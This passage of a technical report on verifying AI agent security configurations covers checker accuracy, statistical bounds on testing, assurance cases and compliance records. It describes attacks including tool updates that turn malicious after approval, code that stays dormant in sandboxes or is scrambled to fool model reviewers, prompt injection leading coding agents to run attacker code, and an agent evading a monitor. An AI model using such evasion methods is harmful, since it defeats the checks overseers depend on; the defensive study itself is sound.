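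The probability that a flag is correct also depends on how common faults are. The static scanner's 75% precision was measured on a set of skills of which about 39% deserved review. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 34% if only 10% deserved review, and under 5% if 1% did. Precision measured on a test set with many faulty examples therefore doesn't apply to a registry where faults are rare. Recall and specificity carry over better, provided that the registry's faults and sound configurations resemble those in the test.

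A second pass is weaker evidence than the formula implies if both checkers tend to miss the same faults. For the 276 registry skills, multiplying the odds by the factors for all three scanners, which assumes that they err independently, would lower the probability from 39% to 18%. Among the skills that all three passed, the true share was 24% according to the reviewers' labels.

The main difficulty in applying any of this to the example company is that reviewers in the registry study labeled skills by whether they looked concerning, not by whether they allowed a particular outcome in a particular deployment. A malicious skill doesn't always succeed. When Zhuang and colleagues ran their 91 malicious tasks with a minimal set of tools, the attack succeeded in 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75 with Kimi K2.6. A skill with no malicious intent can also provide the missing step in a bypass, like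 the one that attaches the project folder to fault reports. None of these studies measured recall for bypasses of that kind. The company can still use the formula, but the recall it enters is a guess unless it has tested the checker on bypasses of its own configuration.

### When every attempt fails

Recall and specificity describe a checker that examines many configurations. A company that attacks one configuration in a sandbox gets a different kind of result, such as 300 attempts and no leak. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

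$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ trials succeeds, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*), so 300 trials without a success give an upper bound of about 1%.

The rule works well for VIPER-MCP's false alarms. Sun and colleagues sampled 130 sound servers from a large collection, matching them to the vulnerable ones by programming language and number of tools, and VIPER-MCP flagged none. Its false-alarm rate on similar servers is therefore probably below $3/130$, or 2.3%. The bound is weak for small samples. A checker that catches all ten planted faults of one kind could still miss up to 26% of faults of that kind (from the exact formula, since $3/n$ is too rough when $n$ is that small).

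Testing can also put an upper bound on how often an agent makes honest mistakes, if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Suppose the customer-service agent completes 300 ordinary tasks in the sandbox without disclosing the credentials. Its true disclosure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% per task, which at 100 tasks a day would mean one leak a day on average. To lower that upper bound to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without a disclosure.

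Repeated variations of one test provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases, for which the rule would give an upper bound of 0.07%, but far fewer than 4,174 of the cases were independent, so the true bound is higher. CatchBench has a similar problem in its records of customer-service agents, because four models each attempted the same 165 tasks. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping the four attempts at each one together. Treating all 660 runs as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

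### Why an attacker breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that future attempts come from the same distribution as the tests, but an attacker chooses attempts that are likely to work. The rule puts an upper bound only on the average success rate over the kind of sequences the tester drew, and one successful sequence is enough for a bypass.

If exactly one of a million possible sequences leaks the credentials, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 99.97% chance of finding nothing. The resulting 1% bound on the average leak rate is correct, since the true average is one in a million. But someone who works out which sequence leaks the credentials can use it every time, with a 100% success rate.

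A test for this kind of attacker has to be adaptive, meaning that the tester uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters using VIPER-MCP, which scores its failed attempts by how close they came and develops the best ones further. The full system triggered vulnerabilities in 120 of the 130 servers. With random selection and the same budget, it triggered them in 77. All 130 servers were vulnerable, so the less adaptive search would have wrongly passed 43 more of them.

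In one test, Tether caught all 344 recorded attacks, which by the rule of three would put the attack success rate below 0.9%. In the other, the agent instructed to get past it initially succeeded in 40% of its attempts. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the attacks were of different kinds and the monitor may have changed between the tests. The later repairs that stopped the agent were a response to its attacks, so a tester who hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds would give better evidence of any remaining weaknesses.

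Adaptive tests can also miss bypasses for reasons unrelated to the configuration. When Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write and score the attempts, VIPER-MCP triggered almost no vulnerabilities because the model refused to write the attempts. With GPT-5.4-mini in the same role, VIPER-MCP succeeded on up to 88 of the same 130 servers. A company that runs such a test should first plant a bypass known to work and see whether the tester finds it. If the tester doesn't, its failure to find others is very little evidence that none exist.

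## Checking the running system and re-checking after changes

A planted bypass shows whether a tester could find a known fault on the day of the test, but the company may be running a different system a month later. A checker examines specific files on one host, with one model driving the agent, so its pass applies only to that configuration $C$ on that host $h$. If either changes, the company has no result for the new combination until someone checks it.

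### What can change after a pass

The owner makes some of these changes but may never hear of others. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, as Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*. An update to the agent software can change how the gate reads the same rules. Users also save new permissions while they work. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that answering a single permission prompt can make a lasting change to the policy.

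Third-party tools can change in more ways. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists new descriptions, addresses and code, compromised dependencies, and series of small changes that each look harmless. Current MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

The host can change while the tools stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of MCP tools over 77 days. One tool, which lists the folders a server may access, began returning a different answer because the machine running the test had changed.

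*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often tools change by examining all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same, though many of these changes only reworded the description. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

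Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each change affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed, so an owner can't use the registry's average to set a sensible expiry date for a pass. Both studies also cover only what servers publish about themselves, so they miss any change in a server's behaviour that leaves its registry entry the same.

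### A harmless tool with a harmful update

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested what happens when a tool's code changes but everything the model sees stays the same. They wrote a tool that tidies text. An update left its name, description, input format and normal results unchanged, but made each call also do one of three harmful things: send a made-up credentials file to a test receiver, place an order through a test service, or overwrite a file.

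They ran the update in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Permissions granted to the old version carried over to the new one. Over 2,100 tasks, the harmful effect occurred almost every time, and the agents returned the correct text in 99.6% of tasks, so someone who looked only at their work would have noticed nothing. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 97.6% and 95.9%.

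The researchers had added a step in which a language model reviewed a tool's code before its first use. When they submitted the harmful version as a new tool, the review blocked it in all 105 rounds. When they submitted the harmless version first and then updated it to the harmful one, the model did not review the code again, and the harmful code ran.

Kan and colleagues then tried several checks at the time of the update. They tested each kind of code review on readable code and on code that a commercial product had scrambled, as some developers do to protect their work.

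| Check | Harmful code stopped or flagged | Harmless code stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the old file, strict limit | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| Similarity to the old file, loose limit | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |
| Model review, readable code | 98.3% | 0 of 100 |
| Model review, scrambled code | 6.7% | 9 of 100 |
| SkillFortify, readable code | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| SkillFortify, scrambled code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
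| SkillSpector without a model, readable code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 20 |
| SkillSpector without a model, scrambled code | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| Monitored run in a sandbox | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

SkillSpector and SkillFortify, another skill scanner, gave harmful and harmless packages the same verdict whenever the code was in the same form. Their verdicts depended on whether the code was readable, so a pass did not indicate whether the update was harmful. The output of all 48 SkillSpector scans also included a warning that the scan covered only part of the package, which an owner who reads only the verdict would miss.

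A reviewing model can reverse its verdict when it sees only part of the code. In a separate test, the model rejected 14 of 15 readable harmful packages when it saw the full code, but accepted all 15 when the researchers limited it to 2,000 characters, which left out the harmful part.

The monitored run did best because it recorded what the tool did, so scrambling the code made no difference. But it could detect only behaviour that occurred during the test. The researchers built a variant that stayed inactive in their sandbox, and it passed all ten audits. When they ran the same files with the same inputs in the ordinary environment, the harmful effect occurred all ten times. The model review rejected the readable form of this variant but accepted the scrambled form, which got past both checks.

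In a test with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average, about six times as long as a model review, and cost less than one cent. That delay may matter to a registry that handles thousands of updates, but not to a company that uses one skill.

Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code someone examined, so that any change cancels it. The usual method is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A hash doesn't limit what the approved code can do, so they also recommend restricting which files and network addresses a tool can reach. The researchers wrote the tools themselves and assumed an attacker who controls a tool's releases. They showed that such an attack works, but not how often anyone attempts it.

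### Testing what is deployed

An owner can't compute a hash of code that runs on someone else's server. The registry is no substitute, since Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records. The owner has to connect to a remote server to find out what it offers and call its tools to find out how it behaves.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) checked running MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. A program collected possible addresses from eleven sources, such as package registries and internet-wide scans. It sent each address the protocol's opening message and counted a server as confirmed only if the reply was valid. Over four runs, it found about 640 different servers.

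A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of the servers. It called their tools with test inputs and looked for signs of a fault, such as an unexpectedly long reply. The rest refused the test messages, replied in a form Corvus couldn't use, or had gone offline. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. In one, a document-search tool passed its input unfiltered to a database.

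Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access to an account, but some of these restricted access with access keys or fixed tokens instead. Padilla gives a count of open servers only for the third run, in which 106 of 464 confirmed servers let anyone call their tools without credentials. Across all 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools listed as running shell commands without authentication. This count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, so it measures what the servers declare.

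The four runs confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. The first used fewer sources, so the early rise is not evidence that the population grew. The later fall is more informative, because 193 of the 464 servers in the third run (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments or test deployments. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical had gone, so the most dangerous ones were more likely to remain. A server that disappears may return at another address with the same fault.

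One person did all of this work, and nobody has measured Corvus's accuracy on servers with known faults, so the number of vulnerabilities is less certain than the number of servers that vanished. Even so, a company that depends on a remote server should check regularly that it is still reaching the server it approved.

### A procedure for re-checking

The company first needs a record of what it checked. The record should include the agent software's version, the model's identifier, a list of programs on the host, and hashes of every settings file, skill file and dependency. For a remote server, it should also include the address and the tool definitions the server returned. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes listing an agent's powers in a versioned file and having a program compare versions before release to flag changes such as a new destructive tool, wider credentials or disabled logging.

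The company then compares the declared settings with the ones in effect. An agent may combine rules from several files, so another file may override the one under review. If the product can export the combined rules, the company should check those. It should also have the agent try a harmless action that the rules forbid. The company can also compare the settings with logs. *KYA* (2026) describes a monitor that records how much human oversight each action received and flags any configuration that declares a different level. In the example deployment, a $140 refund with no recorded approval would show that the approval rule isn't working.

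KYA's monitor also hashes 18 configuration fields, including the agent's standing instructions, tools and model name. The hash can't detect changes in the model's behaviour or in the tools' environment, which the developers exclude from the monitor's scope. The company needs a different way to notice each kind of change.

| What changes | How the company can notice | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
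| Model | A new identifier, or different results on a fixed set of test tasks | Sandbox tasks and anything that relies on a model's judgement |
| Agent software | A new version number | The settings in effect and the gate's decisions |
| Skill or local tool | A different hash for a file or dependency | The whole package, alone and with the current permissions |
| Remote MCP server | A new address, new tool definitions, or different replies to repeated test calls | The server's tools and the data they can receive |
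| Saved permissions | A difference in any settings file after a session | The combined rules |
| Host | A changed list of programs or links, or notice from whoever runs the company host | The search for bypasses in a fresh copy |

Repeated test calls catch only some changes. In *ProbeID*, a fixed version of the test rejected three of seven tools that had changed.

Re-checking only the tools that change most often would save the company effort, but it could miss most changes. In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. Bharti recommends checking whenever a hash changes and re-checking everything at regular intervals.

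A failed check should block the release. The company also has to decide in advance what happens when a check doesn't finish or covers only part of a package. In Lupo and colleagues' system, such cases produce a third result, "inconclusive", and a written policy determines whether the change waits or goes ahead with a recorded exception. If the result is inconclusive for anything that could reach the credentials file, the change should wait.

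### Testing the checker

A checker also changes, especially if it uses a language model. Lupo and colleagues studied this with RepoAudit, a program that uses a model to look for bugs in code. They built a second program that determines whether RepoAudit's past results still justify letting it approve or block code changes. This second program links each result to the model, prompt, code and settings that produced it.

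The researchers collected 40 runs with each of two OpenAI models. When they switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the second program withdrew the old model's evidence and returned "inconclusive". When they kept the same evidence but tightened the policy, the result changed from a pass with exceptions to a fail. Updating one result took about a millisecond, and updating 1,000 took at most 1.62 seconds, so this step needn't slow a release.

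These tests measured only how quickly the program responds to a change. Lupo and colleagues did not plant faults or measure how many bugs RepoAudit finds. Their method can show that evidence about a checker is out of date, but the company still has to produce new evidence, and planting faults is a practical way to do so.

Suppose the company keeps 20 faulty copies of its configuration and requires the checker to catch at least 17. If the checker has recall $R$ and its misses are independent, it meets this requirement with probability

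$$P(X \geq 17) = \sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k} R^k (1-R)^{20-k}$$

A company can test its checker on a set of 20 copies of its configuration with known flaws, and pass the checker if it catches at least 17. A checker with 95% recall would pass 98.4% of the time, while one whose recall has dropped to 60% would pass only 1.6% of the time. Requiring all 20 would be too strict, because even the checker with 95% recall would fail almost two times in three. The set should also include copies without flaws, to measure false alarms. The company should run this test whenever the checker's model, prompt or rules change, and also on a schedule, in case a provider changes the model without notice.

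A working checker can still give a wrong verdict if it reads old data. *RIVA* (2026) reports that agents looking for configuration changes can't reliably distinguish a real change from a faulty reading by one of their tools. Bharti, who operates a scanner, found the same kind of fault in it. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that were no longer published, and 379 of those were already out of date when the scanner issued them. The scanner no longer issues verdicts on copies of the registry more than 24 hours old. The company can test for this fault by giving its checker an outdated copy of the configuration and confirming that it doesn't return a pass.

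### When the third-party skill is updated

Suppose the company in the example has approved a version of the skill that attaches only an error message to each fault report, and the skill's author then releases an update. The agent keeps using the approved version because the company has its own copy. The update has a different hash, which triggers a new check.

The rule scanner and the reviewing model examine the whole package together with the agent's current permissions. If either leaves a file unread, the result is inconclusive. The company then repeats the earlier sandbox test with the update, this time causing a fault in one of the tasks so that the agent files a report. It also runs the same checks on the original version of the skill, which attached the whole project folder, to test whether they catch a known fault.

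Waiting for the checks does little harm while the approved version still works. If the update repairs a security fault, the company can switch the skill off until the checks finish. Once the update passes, the company records its new hashes and releases it. The skill should still have no access to the credentials file, because the update could contain behaviour that stayed inactive during the test.

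The hashes also don't cover anything the skill loads while it runs. If its instructions tell the agent to follow a guide on the author's website, the author can change that guide without changing any file in the package. The company should save a copy of the guide, check it with the rest of the skill, and have the agent read only that copy.

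## Using check results as assurance evidence

Once the updated skill has passed its checks, someone has to decide whether the agent may keep serving customers. That person may be a manager, a business customer's security officer or an insurer, and probably ran none of the checks. They need to know which claim the passes support and what could still make it false, and a list of passes doesn't include either.

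### The parts of an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides that claim into testable parts and gives evidence for each. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, the doubts that would undermine the claim if true. Engineers write assurance cases for products whose failure could injure people. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine learning in operation, one of which presents a safety case for a car's emergency brake that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

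A test result supports a claim only under the conditions of the test. Lupo and colleagues therefore tie each result to a particular claim, configuration, period and decision. If a company changes its agent's permissions in April, a scan from March still accurately describes the old configuration files, but it is no longer evidence about the agent customers are using.

### A case for the credentials file

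The claim "The agent will not disclose the credentials file" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker, the host or what counts as disclosure. A more exact claim is that nobody outside the company will obtain a password or key from the file through the agent, as long as the company runs the approved configuration on its current machine. This should hold even if an outsider controls the third-party skill and writes to the agent as a customer.

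For an outsider to obtain a key, one of the agent's programs has to read it and something has to carry it out of the company. The argument therefore has three parts:

- **Reading:** no program that the agent starts can open the credentials file.
- **Sending:** those programs can send data only to the company host, which shows uploads to no outsider.
- **Continuity:** the settings in force are the ones the company checked, and the agent can't change them.

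Blocking the agent from either reading the file or sending its contents would prevent disclosure, as long as the settings stay in force. Writing the argument out shows that the rule about network addresses doesn't block all sending, because the agent's replies to customers also leave the company and the rule doesn't check what they contain. Until the company checks replies too, the assurance case depends on the agent being unable to read the file.

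| Check | What it supports | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule scanner | Reading: no listed weakness exposes the file | The scanner recognised every file, and somebody has recorded the weakness that matters |
| Model review | Sending: nothing in the skill tells the agent to pass on the contents | The model read the whole package, and the skill's author didn't mislead it |
| Solver | Sending: no permitted request carries data labelled secret | Every copy and summary keeps the label, and the gate works as the formulas describe |
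| Sandbox run | Reading and sending: made-up credentials reached neither the stand-in host nor a test customer | The copy resembles the real machine, and the tasks include whatever triggers a leak |
| Policy audit | The claim itself: employees agree on what counts as disclosure | Their shared reading is the one the company intended |
| Hashes and a forbidden test action | Continuity: the approved files are in use and the gate still refuses the action | The agent loads nothing that the hashes don't cover |

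Each assumption is also a possible defeater, and the company can investigate many of them. For example, moving the credentials file doesn't protect the keys if an old backup in the project folder also contains them. To check for this, the company can search the machine for the keys themselves. If it can't resolve a doubt, the case should record who accepted it and why.

The test environment needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

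Having two barriers helps less if one event can disable both. Suppose each barrier has a 5% chance of a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, both barriers fail with a probability of 0.25%. Now add a 1% chance that someone changes the settings file that controls both. The probability that both fail becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^2 \approx 1.25\%$$

which is five times as high. The figures are invented, but they show why evidence of continuity can matter more than another scan of either barrier.

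An average score could hide this weakness. Lupo and colleagues' software scores each part of a case and takes a weighted average. Three perfect scores and a zero, equally weighted, average 0.75, which could be above the company's threshold. In their software, a policy can also make some parts mandatory, so that failing any one of them fails the whole claim. The company should make continuity mandatory.

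### Claims that a pass can support

If $K$ is a scanner's catalogue and $C$ the configuration, a pass with every rule switched on establishes

$$\forall k \in K:\ \neg\,\text{match}_k(C)$$

which means that no rule in the catalogue matched. The company would like to claim that the configuration isn't bypassable, but the formula contains neither the attacker, the host nor the forbidden outcome, so that claim can't follow from it without further assumptions.

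| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A rule scanner passes | This version of the scanner found no listed weakness in this version of the files | The configuration has no weaknesses |
| A model passes the skill | This model reported nothing serious in the text it read | The skill is safe with any set of permissions |
| A solver finds no counterexample | No permitted request matches this formula | The credentials can't leave the machine |
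| 300 sandbox tasks produce no leak | The agent disclosed nothing in these tasks | An attacker couldn't cause a leak |
| Every check passes | All of the supported claims above | The policy cannot be circumvented |

A proof comes closest to supporting the strongest claim because it covers every request, though only within the model of the system. The other results can lower the estimated probability of a bypass, by an amount that depends on how often each checker misses faults.

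A useful statement that a check passed therefore gives the checker's version, the file hashes, the date, and any rules or folders the owner excluded. "Security scan passed" omits all of this, and a customer who reads it may assume the claim in the right-hand column is true.

### Recording evidence in OSCAL

Someone who relies on these results needs records that another person or program can examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format for security records. In OSCAL, a catalog lists controls, a profile selects the ones that apply to a system, and a component definition describes how a tool implements them. An assessment plan sets out the tests, assessment results record the outcomes, and a plan of action tracks repairs. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires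 OSCAL.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL to AI by adding 16 properties to the description of a control.

| Question | Properties that answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the check measure, and which results are acceptable? | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, severity, type of target |
| When and how does it run, and what follows a failure? | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window, enforcement mode |
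| Why does the organisation run it? | Links to a risk, the treatment of that risk, a policy and an objective |
| Why is the threshold acceptable? | Justification, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, record of consulting stakeholders |

For its sandbox test, the company could define the metric as the number of outgoing messages that contain the made-up credentials, with a threshold of zero. The enforcement mode would be "block", so any leak would stop the release. The other two modes only warn someone or record the failure. The justification might be that a single leaked key lets an outsider into the company's systems.

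None of the 16 properties records which attacker the test assumed or how often the checker misses a fault. The company could add a property for each, because programs that read the format ignore properties they don't recognise.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on two types of system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. One was a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 records. Their software ran three checks on the data and two on the trained model, and four of the five passed. The other check compared outcomes between age groups and found a ratio of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software recorded a risk and opened a repair item. The researchers then reweighted the data by gender. This did not fix the age problem, so the repair item correctly stayed open.

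The other system was a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in body scans. The software recorded 37 results for different groups of patients, but the paper doesn't give the scores. This trial mainly shows that the format also works for a model somebody else trained.

Both trials were demonstrations by the format's developers, one of whom founded the company that maintains the software. Neither trial involved a language model or an outside auditor.

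The paper also reports the ratio between men and women in the credit data as 0.818 in the results table, which passes the limit of 0.80, but as 0.787 in the text, which fails it. NIST's validator would accept a file with either number because it tests the file's structure, not whether its contents are true.

### A check that ran and a control that works

A valid record can prove that a check ran without proving that the control works. To document a check, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' software hashes the data and the model, lists the installed software, and traces which functions the program called. An auditor can use these records to confirm what the software tested, but not whether the test could have detected a fault.

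For the credentials file, different records would establish different things:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A log entry that the scanner finished | The check ran |
| Hashes of the files it read, identical to those in use | The check covered the deployed files |
| A report of a weakness that the company planted | The check can find that weakness |
| The gate's refusal of a harmless forbidden action | The control stops that action |
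| Failed attacks by a skilled tester who knows the configuration | The tester found no bypass in the time available |

Companies can easily collect the first two records automatically, so they may have thousands and still have no evidence that the control works. Lupo and colleagues also warn that a run can look successful even though the configuration that ran isn't the one the company approved.

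### What payment-card certificates missed

Certification by automated scan has already been tested in the payment card industry. Online shops that handle card data have to meet the industry's security standard, PCI DSS, and show their bank that they do. Most do this with a questionnaire they fill in themselves and a quarterly scan by an outside service.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 planted weaknesses. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the rules required shops to fix 26 of those. The researchers had six commercial services scan the shop. For each service, the researchers fixed only what it demanded, ordered another scan, and counted the weaknesses that remained when it certified the shop.

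| Service | Weaknesses detected, of 29 | Left in the certified shop | Detected, but no repair required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved service A | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Approved service B | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Approved services C and D, which share a scanner | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Unapproved service E | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Unapproved service F | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified a shop that still sent passwords over an unencrypted connection. All six also detected that its database was open to the internet, but only A and B refused a certificate because of it, although the scanning guidelines require automatic failure. The body of the paper reports that five of the six services broke the guidelines, while the abstract reports that all six did. The skill detectors described earlier similarly identified an attack but rated it too low to block.

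Price and scanning activity were both poor guides to quality. Services C and D cost $2,995 and $495 a year but gave the same results. The scanner they share sent the shop 147,038 requests over more than three hours. Its log would have been strong evidence of a thorough scan, but it found none of the eight weaknesses in the shop's own web pages and forms.

Certification also led to some unnecessary work. Service A reported a database injection flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate.

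Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 real websites that accept cards, using 17 tests that wouldn't disturb them. Of these sites, 1,031 (86%) had at least one weakness that should have prevented certification. This evidence is limited because the researchers assumed that the sites held certificates without confirming it. One weakness, the lack of a check on scripts from other sites, affected 760 sites. Some banks may also have failed to read the scan reports. The experiment with the planted weaknesses is better evidence, since the researchers knew exactly what each service had certified.

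### Security problems under full compliance

Better scanners would not have found weaknesses that the standard itself allows. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in three US standards, which protect federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. Teams of three to six researchers read each standard line by line and noted the security problems that would remain if an organisation did everything the standard required and nothing more.

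The researchers found 148 problems and rated 28 of them high or extremely high risk. In 76 cases, the standard left out details that an organisation needs to carry out a process securely. Another 45 could directly lead to a data breach, 24 came from ambiguous wording, and three were unenforceable rules.

Four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the problems, with priority for the most serious.

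| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Confirmed by experts | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 problems in total, but the expert on the electric grid, who had helped to write its standards, confirmed only one of nine. That expert objected that the researchers had read one document in isolation, when others in the same series close some of the gaps. This is a fair criticism of the study's method. But the same expert had audited facilities that did only what the standard required, and all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as checklists.

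Two requirements for payment cards apply only if a company has installed certain kinds of monitoring, so a company without that monitoring complies automatically. A checker for AI agents could easily have the same fault if it examined sandbox settings only when it found a sandbox. It should report a missing sandbox as a failure.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for faults. The grid expert pointed out that operators can face fines for violations they discover and report themselves. Similarly, a company that punishes staff for every failed check may end up with checks that rarely fail.

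### What current laws require

The newest AI laws apply mainly to developers of the most capable models. California and New York have transparency, safety and reporting rules for these developers, and Illinois added its own in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first state law to require yearly independent third-party audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents. The audits are required from 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

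According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. It also requires each large developer to write and follow its own framework for catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore pass a compliance audit even if its framework has serious omissions, much like the standards that Stevens and colleagues studied. The auditor may also have less incentive to be strict because the developer hires it, as online shops hire their scanning services.

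Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these providers since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can run its own evaluation of a model if the provider's information is insufficient.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expected these to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers who follow an officially recognised technical standard will be presumed to comply. The first such standard was still a draft when Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote.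 They regard certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as the best available sign of diligence, but it concerns how an organisation is run and doesn't supply the technical evidence the Act requires.

A developer's own automated checks would not satisfy the Illinois audit requirement or Article 55, though auditors and testers can presumably use such checks. None of these laws is likely to require an audit of the company in the example, which neither develops large models nor uses AI for a purpose like credit scoring, so the company will mostly have to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

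### How far to rely on automated checks

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna et al., 2026) argues that companies should replace periodic statements by staff with evidence that machines collect continuously. Gathering evidence by hand typically takes more than 100 hours per audit, and a change to the system can make the evidence inaccurate before the auditor reads it. An automated check can apply the same criteria after every change. No company could afford to have an expert review every new permission and skill update, so without automated checks, routine changes would often go unchecked.

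Evidence from the probes that Bandara and colleagues designed can be incomplete. The probes read information about settings but deliberately avoid source code, prompts and personal data. This protects privacy, but a probe could confirm that the company's network rule is switched on and still miss the skill's instruction to attach the project folder. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's risks also depend on behaviour that someone has to test actively.

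Their proposal is also largely conceptual, which is typical of the field. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes among their 44 studies but few tests in realistic production settings or over long periods. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies qualified (Cohen's kappa of 0.28), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

A more cautious position treats automated checks as a minimum and adds attacks by independent testers. The evidence favours this position for any claim about a determined attacker. The tests of Tether showed that a monitor can block every recorded attack and still fail against an agent that adapts. Independence also matters. The payment-card services could have found the planted weaknesses, but nobody knew how many they missed until outsiders set up the experiment.

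Independent testing is slow and expensive, so the company could commission it before launch and after major changes, such as adding a tool that can send data, and rely on automated checks in between. The testers should receive the full configuration and the assurance case so they can attack the case's assumptions.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that organisations should keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, because current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from untrusted data and checking will not change that. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI review untrusted software for security problems. Instructions planted in the software led the agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine, despite the products' existing protections.

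A single demonstration proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. The institute's argument is strongest against protections that depend on the model's judgement or on a tired human approver. It is weaker against isolation, since an agent can't disclose a file that none of its programs can reach, even if an attacker misleads it. But isolation can't protect data that the agent needs for its work, and in critical infrastructure the agent's legitimate powers may be dangerous by themselves.

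The institute also advises ordinary businesses against using any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. The agent in the example reads customers' messages, loads a third-party skill and works on the company's software, so the advice applies to it even with the credentials file out of reach. The company could split the work between two agents, one that answers customers but can't run code, and one that works on the software but never sees customers' messages. The second agent would still have to work without the third-party skill.
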